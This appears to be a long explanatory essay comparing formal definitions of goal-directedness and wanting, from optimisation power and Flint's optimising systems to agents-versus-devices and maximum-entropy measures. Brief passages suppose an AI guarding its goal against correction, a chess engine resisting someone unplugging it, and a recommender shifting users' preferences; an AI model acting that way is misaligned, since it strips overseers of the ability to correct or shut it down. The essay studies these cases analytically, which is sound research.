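Yudkowsky reads the score as a measure of how surprising such a good outcome would be if nothing were optimising, so a high score is evidence of an optimiser. One commenter pointed out an exception. If every optimiser we might plausibly meet would score at least 100 bits, an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome that good has only a 1 in 1,024 probability of happening by chance.

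Counting every outcome equally is arbitrary when some happen on their own far more often than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of two bits then means the default had a one in four chance of producing an outcome at least this good. The score depends heavily on which default is chosen. A commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought that finding the right default was basically the entire problem.

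The score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a variant that measures utilities relative to the worst outcome, then uses the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, the best accounts for two thirds of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome, worth −1,000 but with no chance of happening, changes the first three values to 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002. The best then accounts for about a third of the total, and the score rises to 1.58 bits although nothing that can happen has changed.

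A worse problem with optimisation power as a definition of wanting is that it depends on how rare the outcome is, not on how persistently the system pursues it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that it was tricked. It scores roughly 1 bit, because about half the possible outcomes would have met its goal anyway. Another commenter compares two requirements for an output of 10 million bits. If no two neighbouring bits may be the same, only two strings qualify, and the score is 9,999,999 bits. If the bits must form a pleasant song, millions of times more strings qualify, so the score is lower, though the song seems much harder to produce.

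Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who tried strings at random, and learned only whether each had passed, would find it harder than the song. This defends the score well as a measure of rarity, but it doesn't help with the coin, since by Soares's test the AI wants its outcome about as much as anything could. Some other scores count policies instead of outcomes.

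### A basin and a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a definition much closer to Soares's. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one with a large set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, and a smaller set of target configurations. The system tends to move from anywhere in the basin into the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders with materials, food and a blueprint is an example. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back and still finish the house.

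A short computer program can do the same. To find the square root of two, Flint's program starts with a guess x of 1, then repeatedly calculates the slope of (x² − 2)² and moves the guess a small step downhill. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed this way. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, a guess of exactly 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 100 overshoots by more each time with his step size.

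Billiard balls bouncing around a table also come to rest eventually, but nudging one changes where they all stop, so they have no target set. A satellite knocked out of its orbit stays in the new one.

If a system follows fixed laws, recovery from disturbance isn't really a separate condition, because a disturbed state is another starting state, and the system will reach the target from any state in the basin. The definition therefore depends on how much smaller the target set is than the basin, and Flint sets no threshold. Yudkowsky's logarithm would at least provide a scale, on which a basin 1,024 times the size of the target scores 10 bits.

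Flint differs from Yudkowsky mainly in considering agent and surroundings together, rather than starting with an agent that acts on the rest of the world. A tree counts as an optimising system because it grows back towards full size after losing a branch or even its trunk, yet nobody can divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot moving a vase does divide that way, a property Flint calls *duality*. The robot is also *retargetable*, since a tiny change to its memory gives it a new destination for the vase. Retargeting a tree to grow leaves of a different shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

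### A ball, a thermostat and a bottle cap

A ball in a bowl (a valley in Flint's version) rolls to the bottom from wherever someone drops it, so it is a weak optimising system. A small barrier on the slope stops the ball, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint sees no sharp line between the two cases, only increasing robustness, and wanting in Soares's sense also comes in degrees. Calling the ball an optimiser is a modest claim, and *Defining optimization* counts simple systems with an attractor as optimisers, though boring ones.

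The ball's optimisation power depends on the default. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 equal patches, rank lower patches as better and take a random patch as the default, reaching the lowest patch scores 10 bits. If the default is whatever happens when nobody interferes, the ball scores 0, because it reaches the bottom by default. Yudkowsky has another reason not to credit the ball with a goal. He thinks talk of goals is useful when we can disturb a system and can't predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict where it will end up. We can predict the ball's steps, so we don't need to give it a goal, just as we don't need to say that a coin always wants to come up heads when we can say that it always comes up heads. He accepts that this test depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind might predict a human brain the way we predict the moving parts of a machine.

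Neither Yudkowsky's post nor Flint's works through the example of a thermostat. If a room on a winter's day is equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures, from 5 to 36 degrees, a thermostat that brings it to 20 reaches 1 outcome in 32, which is 5 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. On Flint's definition, the room, heater and thermostat together have a basin that covers all those temperatures and a target at 20, and they recover when someone opens a window. They also divide into a device and the air it heats, and turning the dial changes the target. In both respects the thermostat is more like the robot than the ball, although it fails if someone wires it to a cooler.

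Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, uses Abram Demski's example of a bottle cap to argue against definitions that compare an outcome with what would otherwise have happened. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, and with it, the water stays in. If each molecule in a half-litre bottle is equally likely by default to be inside or outside, keeping them all inside scores one bit per molecule. The total is over 10²⁵ bits, far more than a chess engine could score in a game. But Filan says the cap is only a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in. The cap does not meet Flint's definition, because the target set is no smaller than the basin. A molecule that gets out has no tendency to return, so both sets consist of the arrangements with the water inside. The cap also fails Soares's test, because it does nothing to get back on once someone unscrews it.

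Filan grants that Yudkowsky's rule about simpler descriptions also excludes the cap, so he offers a harder case, his liver. His liver is complicated, and if it stopped working he would have less money, but it would be odd to say that the liver is trying to make him rich. Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimising system for money, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That answer is reasonable for the liver, but in alignment people often need to know which part of a system has the goal. If a company and its AI model together reliably produce some outcome, it matters a lot which of them is aiming at it. Filan thinks a definition should refer to the mechanism, so that we can check a program for optimisation before we run it.

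### A goal written as a probability distribution

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes a mechanism that could keep a system returning to its target. In Levine's presentation, the agent has a model of the world and a *goal distribution* g, which gives a higher probability to observations the agent prefers. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), and the agent tries to keep its expected surprise low. For example, if an agent's goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37 degrees, a lower body temperature has high surprise, so the agent puts on a coat to stay warm.

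For example, if g is 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold, the surprise is 0.32 bits for warm and 2.32 bits for cold. If the creature has a 90% chance of being warm in a coat and a 50% chance without one, its expected surprise is 0.52 bits with the coat and 1.32 bits without.

This is expected utility in a different notation. If the utility of a history is the sum of log g(x) over its observations, the policy that minimises expected surprise also maximises expected utility. Conversely, Levine notes that any bounded utility on observations is log g plus a constant. John Wentworth had similarly connected maximising utility with minimising description length. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds that, with the right choice of logarithm, Wentworth's conversion only adds a constant to the utility function, so it gives no independent way to measure optimisation in bits.

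Active inference does add something that ordinary utility lacks. The agent scores each policy by

Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ),

and prefers lower scores. Here zₜ is the hidden state of the world at step t, and I(zₜ; xₜ) is the information that the agent expects the observation xₜ to give about it. A utility maximiser values information only for what it can do with it later. This agent values information directly, one step ahead, which Levine describes as a cheaper substitute for full planning.

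Critics have objected that an agent that minimises surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. They are right about an agent that measures surprise by its own predictions. Suppose it must choose between a dark room and a lit room where a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. Its expected surprise is 0 bits in the dark room, because it knows exactly what it will see, and 1 bit in the lit room.

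The standard answer measures surprise by the goal distribution and includes the information term. Let g give probability 0.4 to darkness and 0.3 each to seeing heads and seeing tails. The dark room now scores 1.32. The lit room has an expected surprise of 1.74, minus 1 bit for learning which way up the coin is, so it scores 0.74. The agent chooses the lit room for its lower score, even though g gives darkness the highest probability.

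That answers the objection but gives up part of what made the theory interesting. The goal distribution is a preference expressed as probabilities, not a forecast of what the agent will observe, and an agent that puts enough weight on darkness will still sit in the dark. The stone is also a problem again, because it does as well as it can by every goal distribution. And the scale of the utilities now matters. Multiplying them all by 3 doesn't change what a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent chooses, but in this example it raises the advantage of darkness from 0.42 bits to 1.25. That is more than the 1 bit of information in the lit room, so the agent switches to the dark one.

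### Trying to get

Levine points out that perception changes beliefs to fit the world, while action changes the world to fit the goal. Philosophers make the same contrast between belief and desire, and trace it to Elizabeth Anscombe. She also wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The most widely held theory of desire starts from this thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In the theory's simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about.

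A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, though she doesn't want to, so wanting something must be more than being disposed to act so as to bring it about. Michael Smith defends a more careful version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault and, out of nerves, serves that way without wanting to double-fault. Soares's test of whether behavior reaches the same outcome despite obstacles helps with both cases. If a therapist helps the woman to speak fluently, she doesn't look for another way to stutter, and if someone lowered the net, the tennis player wouldn't adjust his serve to make sure he hit it.

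Soares's definition does worse with desires that don't lead to results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who desire never to have been born, or that pi be a rational number. A defender of the action theory can call these mere wishes, but that reply doesn't work for a prisoner in a locked cell who wants, in the ordinary sense, to get out and never does. On Smith's version he still wants to get out, because he would take any way out he believed would work. Soares, Yudkowsky and Flint all measure wanting together with ability, so their tests barely distinguish a prisoner who has tried everything from one who doesn't care.

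Other theories identify desire with taking pleasure in a thing, with seeing it as good, or with having one's attention drawn to reasons for it. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. In his view, to desire something is to use a representation of it to drive reward-based learning, and desire's effects on action and pleasure are incidental. Carolyn Morillo identifies the same system's activity with pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence for Schroeder's view, including the finding that rats still enjoy tastes after losing their reward systems.

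In Schroeder's theory, a desire can stay constant while behaviour varies. Someone may be slower to help a child when sleepy than when wide awake, yet care about the child just as much. But the theory also implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still desire sunny days, which many people find hard to accept. If Schroeder is right, a system's response to obstacles can be evidence of what it wants, but wanting can't be defined by that response. It would also follow that a chess engine that no longer learns wants nothing, however well it plays.

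Philosophers also disagree about whether wanting follows expected utility. The orthodox view among philosophers of language is roughly that you want something if you prefer some way of getting it to the alternatives. House insurance is a problem for this view. Suppose a policy costs $50 and there is a 1% chance of a fire that does $100,000 of damage. The best possible result is to have no policy and no fire, but a sensible person wants the policy. Expected utility explains why, since going without costs $1,000 on average. Milo Phillips-Brown criticizes the orthodox view and uses expected utility in his own account of "want".

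Zyglewicz argues against all such accounts in *Wanting is Not Expected Utility*. In his example, Susan cares only that her date is at least as tall as she is, and she thinks that preferring any nationality would be prejudiced. She then learns that Dutch people are the tallest on average. Dating a Dutch person now has a higher expected utility, but it seems false that she wants to date a Dutch person. He also suggests that the orthodox view can handle the insurance case, because a life without fire or insurance is attractive only to someone who knows there will be no fire.

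One could defend the expected-utility definition by adding Susan's principle to her utility function, so that choosing by nationality lowers her utility. But the principle has to be there from the start, because a maximiser with only Susan's stated aim would use the statistics and look for Dutch people. Humans don't want everything that would serve their goals, and a definition that replaces wanting with expected utility misses this unless someone adds such principles to the utility function.

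### Wants that survive growth

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, asks what "wants" would have to mean if we hope to build an AI that wants not to kill everyone. He suggests that when a human deeply wants something, it has a good chance of happening unless it is very difficult or costly. Soares's definition covers this, but Benson-Tilsen adds that the person uses new knowledge and skills for the want rather than against it, and will if necessary become someone more able to achieve it. They interpret the want sensibly, don't push it so far that it stops being good, and don't abandon it at the last minute for something else. They keep doing all this as they learn and change, and they notice and correct themselves when they start to fail. He also asks that a want be *specifiable*, so that someone can choose what it will be.

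Growth is an unusual obstacle because it changes the system that has to overcome it. A robot might get around every barrier in a valley and still lose its goal when it learns something that changes how it thinks. Making the goal specifiable also makes it easier to lose, because the tiny change in memory that lets an engineer retarget Flint's robot could happen by accident. Flint notes that flipping one sign might make the robot push the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. A system that guarded its goal against all such changes would also resist correction. Benson-Tilsen thinks an AI must stay open to correction throughout, because human wants are provisional and often unclear.

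He doubts that all these features go together even in humans, who may want both complete freedom for everyone and no torture anywhere. People also differ in how many means they will use to get what they want. One chess player tries to win by finding the soundest moves, while another would bribe the opponent or hack the computer that runs the game.

Most of the verdicts on the four test systems are inferred from the definitions. The stone no longer counts as wanting anything, since it stays wherever someone puts it and has no tendency to move towards a smaller set of states. (Flint makes a similar point about a rock on a beach.) The thermostat wants a room at 20 degrees, though it can overcome few obstacles. The chess engine wants checkmate, but only through moves on the board. The lookup table wants checkmate exactly as much as the engine does, by both Soares's test and optimisation power,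 but the two differ in retargetability. Reversing one sign in the engine's scoring of positions would make it play to lose, while making the table play to lose would mean rewriting nearly every entry.

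## Agents and devices: which description predicts better

Soares and Flint judge a system by where it ends up, whereas Dennett judges it by how an observer can best predict what it will do. He describes three ways to predict. Under the *physical stance*, the observer uses the laws of physics and what she knows about the system's parts. Under the *design stance*, she assumes that the system works as its maker intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Under the *intentional stance*, she treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

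Nobody could predict a chess computer's moves by tracing the currents in its chips, but any chess player can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming it wants to win. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way. However, the same strategy works for a stone if we assume it wants to lie still. We therefore have to ask whether treating a system as an agent predicts its behavior better than a simpler description does.

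### The calculation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this question into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a goal that the system pursues fairly well. The observer has a record of what the system sensed and did, and proceeds as follows:

1. List the possible devices. Each gives a probability for the next output, based on the history. Give each device a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
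2. List the possible goals, each a utility function, and weight them in the same way. For each goal, work out the best actions at every step. Assume that the system takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and makes some other choice with probability ε.
3. Calculate the probability that each device gives to the outputs on record. Call the weighted average D.
4. Do the same for each goal, averaging over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Call the weighted average A.
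5. Give each of the two classes a prior probability of ½. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D).

Averaging over ε allows for an agent's mistakes. Suppose a system has four moves available at each step, only one of which is best for some goal. If it makes the best move ten times out of ten, its behaviour has probability 1/11 under that goal. With one mistake in ten moves the probability is 1/330, still far higher than the one in a million for random guessing. However, all mistakes count equally, so a chess player's second-best move lowers the probability as much as giving away a queen.

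Here is an example of the whole calculation with made-up numbers. A robot vacuum cleaner makes eight moves and ends at its charging dock. The observer considers two devices with equal weights, one that turns at random when it hits something and one that zigzags. The eight moves have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0004 under these devices, so D is 0.0012. The observer also considers two goals with equal weights, reaching the dock and reaching the door. The moves have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0008 under these goals, so A is 0.0104. The probability that the vacuum cleaner is an agent is 0.0104 ÷ 0.0116, or about 0.90.

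### Six paths on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that they moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent class had four goals, one for each balloon. A device's move depended on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The device class started with a probability of ¼ for each move in every context and updated these probabilities as the triangle moved. If the triangle made the same move each time a context came up, the probability of that move rose to 2/5, then ½, and so on.

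The table gives their scores for six paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the class assigned to the path, so lower is better. The odds follow from the difference between the scores.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
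| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to a balloon, 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

These verdicts mostly match what a person would say, although Orseau and colleagues leave a proper comparison with human judgement to future work. But some of the huge odds depend more on what the two classes contain than on how the triangle behaves. For example, a person could say that the triangle that turns at each wall wants to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list. On the random path, both classes did slightly worse than giving every move a probability of ¼, which would have scored 138.63. The method still favours the device, because it has to divide all the probability between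 two poor descriptions.

The result for the path that changes balloons depends on the assumption that agents can switch goals partway through. The agents score 30.30 with this assumption and 92.14 without it. Without it, the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favor of classifying the path as a device.

The formulas also give at least one odd result. Suppose a hockey puck slides ten cells down an empty corridor towards a balloon. The device class gives this path a probability of 1/286, because the probability it assigns to the puck continuing rises only gradually as the puck moves. The agent class gives the path a probability of at least 1/44, which is 1/4 for the right goal times 1/11 for making the best move ten times in a row. The formulas therefore classify the puck as an agent, by odds of at least 6.5 to 1.

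### Larger tests

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues used only small grids, and they try a related ratio in larger settings. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by optimizing, or nearly optimizing, a randomly chosen reward function, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. Nobody can go through every reward function, so they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the score is p ÷ (1 − p), so a policy rated at 0.9 scores 9.

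The paper's first test used 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Half were given policies built for a reward, and the other half were given random policies. The most useful clue for telling them apart was how often a policy chose to stay where it was. Policies built for a reward did this less often. The paper also reports that the method works on some simple computer games.

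Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths word problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word), and others from only one or ten random tokens in each text. They meant this to imitate frequent and rare rewards, since rare rewards require planning further ahead. A classifier using the models' internal activations then correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of maths problems, from one token to ten to all. Xu and Rivera call this preliminary evidence. It shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, but a model that learned from one token per text doesn't obviously have more of a goal than one that learned from all of them.

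### Reading internal states as beliefs

Orseau's method uses only behaviour, so it must give the same score to a chess engine and a lookup table of the engine's moves. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead examine the system's internal workings. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden. The agent's actions affect the hidden state, the agent's observations give partial information about it, and the reward depends on the hidden state and the action.

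Their system is a machine with internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and its state determines its output. To interpret it as an agent, we choose a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns a belief to every internal state m, where a belief is a probability for each hidden state. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

- Whenever an input moves the machine from m to m′, the belief ψ(m′) is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and taking into account the machine's output and the new input.
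- In every state m, the machine's output is the best action for the belief ψ(m).

Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with such an interpretation an agent. The interpretation has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to predict better than a physical description. The beliefs it attributes to the machine don't have to be true, and the machine never observes the rewards.

The example uses a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as its probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Following Sondik's solution, the machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0, which represents certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine outputs 1, and in the POMDP the hidden state then becomes 1 or 2 with equal probability. The next input is 1 with probability 1/5 if the new hidden state is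 1, and 3/5 if it is 2. If the input is 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 that the hidden state is now 1. The machine's update rule for this input, 15/(6m + 20) − ½, also changes m from 0 to 0.25.

Looking inside restricts which beliefs we can attribute to a system. Suppose two programs control the two-button machine from the first section, and both always press left. One stores the colour of the first flash and the other stores nothing. If we treat both as wanting to press left, we can say that the first program learns which box it faces, since its state after a green flash differs from its state after a red one. We can't say this of the second program, because its state is the same in both cases. At most we can treat it as certain from the start that it faces the steady box. (A red flash would then be impossible according to its beliefs, and Biehl and Virgo's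 conditions place no constraint on what happens after an impossible input.)

But this doesn't separate the chess engine from the lookup table. The whole position is visible in chess, so both machines can have an internal state that we read as certainty about where the pieces are, and both update it correctly when the next position arrives. The second condition requires the move to be the best one for the belief, but the machine can find that move by search or in a table. A definition that distinguished the two would have to refer to the computation between the belief and the move.

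The conditions are also both too strict and too loose. They require exact Bayesian updating, so a system that only approximates Bayes' rule under a given interpretation doesn't qualify under that interpretation. Yet any machine that updates deterministically qualifies under some interpretation. In one such interpretation, the hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state, and the reward is 1 for the output the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other. The machine then knows the hidden state perfectly and always acts optimally.

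Beliefs inferred from behaviour alone can also be misleading. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats a system as trying to succeed at least once, without necessarily knowing when it has. Suppose a job applicant wants at least one offer, and her first application has a 90% chance of success. Her second application matters only if the first one fails, so she should write it as if the first had failed. An observer who saw only what she wrote might conclude that she expected a rejection. Knowing that she remembers writing a strong first application would help the observer correct this mistake. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system acts optimally for some attributed beliefs and goal, we can always update those beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided we also assume at each step that the system has not yet succeeded.

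### Who chooses the classes

The result of Orseau's method depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. Suppose the observer of the vacuum cleaner adds a third device, which follows the wall on its left and gives the eight moves a probability of 0.03. If each device has a weight of one third, D rises to 0.0108 and the probability of an agent falls from 0.90 to 0.49, even though the vacuum cleaner's moves are the same. The result also depends on the prior of ½. If the observer had considered only the two original devices but thought that one machine in a hundred was an agent, the probability of an agent would have been 0.08.

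Orseau and colleagues suggest including every device that a computer program can describe and giving a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, as in the Solomonoff prior. This should help with the puck, since "keep going" is a very short program. But a program that contains a planner and a goal is also a device. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the probability that the agent class assigns to the record can never exceed the device class's by more than a factor of about 2^1000, however long the record is. That limit is enormous, but it might be only a few bits in a programming language with a built-in planning command.

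A long record can also lead to the chess engine being classified as a device. Suppose its source code takes a million bits, and the goal of winning leaves an average of two bits of uncertainty about each move. The source code predicts every move exactly, so after about 500,000 moves it becomes the better description. A goal of playing exactly the engine's moves could predict them equally well, but that goal contains a copy of the code. Dennett's stance is useful because people can't run the source code in their heads, but the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for the computation needed to run a program.

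The *speed prior* also penalises programs that take a long time to run, so a device that contains a planner is penalised for the time it spends planning. Agents are still not penalised for planning, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on goals, so that a 20-bit goal gets a weight of 2^−40 instead of 2^−20. They don't derive this correction from a more basic principle, and it could determine whether a borderline system is classified as an agent or a device.

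Their main reply to such objections is that they intend the verdict to be relative. They call it a subjective probability, which includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. Abel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measure of agency depends on a frame of reference. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that verdicts will vary with the level of agency an observer assumes, from pursuing a fixed goal to switching goals to generating new ones. The path that changes balloons is a clear example. This relativity seems acceptable if observers state their assumptions, but it means that "the system is an agent with probability 0.9" is incomplete without the two lists and their weights.

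McGregor and colleagues raise a different challenge. Using the familiar construction of rewarding a system for doing exactly what it does, they show that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of environment and goal (the full proofs are in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, 2025). Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out that a deterministic system is an agent. Orseau's method can partly address this with a prior that penalises complex goals. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework can't identify which attributions are more natural. An entropy-based measure, covered in the next section, avoids the list of devices by calculating how well one given goal explains behaviour.

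### Predictions about unfamiliar situations

Even if everyone agreed on the classes and the priors, the intentional stance would not support the case for AI risk, Rohin Shah argues in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). That case predicts that an AI system will do something new and catastrophic after deployment because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, none of the evidence comes from situations in which the prediction was human extinction, so we would still need a reason to expect the stance to keep working there. Shah says that anyone who accepts this definition of agency should conclude that AI risk wasn't about agency.

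Orseau's calculation cannot use ordinary games to distinguish between two goals for the chess engine, "win" and "win using only moves on the board". Both goals lead to the same moves in every such game, so they give the same probability to any record of those games. Even after a million games, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where the prior put them. The goals lead to different actions only when someone reaches for the power cable. A prior that favours short descriptions would make "win" more probable, and so would wrongly predict that the engine will try to stop the person if it can.

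In reply, jbkjr says that we can require an intentional description to predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. To build one, we would need further assumptions about how the system works and what its training favours. On this view, the intentional stance still explains what people mean by "agent", and the assumptions about the mechanism explain why the predictions should hold in new situations. Shah agrees. Ohmura and colleagues make the related criticism that predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires doesn't explain what causes the behaviour.

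The intentional stance therefore has a smaller role in alignment. It can suggest which goals to investigate, but a safety argument also needs evidence about how the system works internally, or tests in which the candidate goals lead to different actions.

In an informal discussion, Orseau and colleagues classify a falling stone as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. If a stone at rest has only one possible output, every device and every goal predicts it perfectly, so the probability that it is an agent stays at ½. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting". AlphaGo's policy network can play go well without any search. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short,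 so they think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it. By the same reasoning, the chess engine and the lookup table are agents to the same degree, at least for an observer who can't run the engine's code. Biehl and Virgo's definition lets us interpret all four systems as agents, even if only in the trivial way.

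## Measuring how well a given goal explains behaviour

Adding one device to the observer's list can nearly halve the probability that Orseau's method gives for an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses no such list. Its score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better a given goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. MEG is another attempt to quantify the intentional stance, but it measures an amount of evidence rather than a probability and has no fixed upper limit.

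### A mouse in a two-arm maze

A mouse is at a fork in a maze. The cheese is in either the left arm or the right arm, with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which. It takes the arm with the cheese 90% of the time.

To score the mouse, we need a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. "It always takes the cheese" is too strict, because a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues build a more forgiving prediction from *entropy*, which is the average uncertainty about the next action:

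H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible actions and p is the probability of each. A mouse that chooses at random has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always takes the cheese has an entropy of 0. The 90% mouse has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

If cheese is worth 1 and an empty arm −1, the 90% mouse has an expected utility of 0.8. Other policies also reach 0.8, such as taking the cheese every time it is on the left and 80% of the time it is on the right. The *maximum-entropy policy* for a given expected utility is the most random policy that achieves it, so using it assumes nothing about the mouse except its expected utility. For 0.8, that policy takes the cheese 90% of the time on either side.

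The score then takes three steps:

1. Find the maximum-entropy policy for every expected utility that the system could achieve, from the worst to the best.
2. For each of these policies, work out the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actual actions.
3. Take the highest of these averages and subtract the average for uniformly random guessing.

In symbols, for a policy π and a utility function U,

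MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log m(d) − log 1/n)].

The maximum is over the maximum-entropy policies m, and the average is over what happens when the system follows π. The sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action the system takes, n is the number of available actions, and m(d) is the probability of d under m, given what the system knows at that point.

The best prediction for the 90% mouse is the policy that takes the cheese 90% of the time. Its average log probability is −0.469 bits, and random guessing gets −1, so the mouse scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give scores in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats), so the same mouse would score 0.368. Their own example, a mouse that takes the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

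MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten runs of the maze with a mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time give about 5.3 bits on average, or odds of roughly 40 to 1. A mouse that always goes left scores 0, because it finds the cheese only half the time and no degree of interest in cheese predicts its choices better than guessing. A mouse that takes the empty arm 90% of the time gets the same score as the cheese-seeker, 0.531, because a goal can predict behaviour just as well when the system works against it. They mention that multiplying the score by −1 for systems that do worse than chance would separate the two, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

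### Several steps, and small mistakes

When the system makes a series of decisions and can see the whole state of the world each time, each maximum-entropy policy gives an action d a probability proportional to exp(βQ(d)). Here β is a number that represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. Q(d) is the value of the action, worked out backwards from the last step:

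Q(d) = E[U + (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(d′))],

where U is the utility received at this step and the sum runs over the actions d′ available at the next one. The term with the logarithm is a softened maximum. It counts the next step as slightly better than its best action when there are several good ones.

This handles mistakes better than the ε in Orseau's method, which treats a chess player's second-best move the same as losing a queen. Suppose three moves are worth 1, 0.9 and −1, and β is 5. The policy takes them with probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0.003%, so a near miss lowers the system's score only slightly, while a blunder lowers it a lot.

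To find the right β, an algorithm starts with some value, calculates the policy, and compares that policy's expected utility with what the system achieves. If the system does better, the algorithm raises β, and if it does worse, the algorithm lowers β. For the 90% mouse, starting from β = 0, the predicted mouse gets 0 and the real one gets 0.8, so β rises to log 3 (about 1.1), where both get 0.8. The accuracy of the prediction has only one peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't settle on a wrong value. For a perfect mouse, β grows forever, but the score still converges to 1 bit.

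### When nobody knows the goal

Someone might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. The class can be all the utility functions on a chosen set of variables, such as the users' opinions a month later. The mouse and cheese example effectively has three candidates: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. The first two always give the same score.

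In larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function and is adjusted along with β. This search can miss the best values, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

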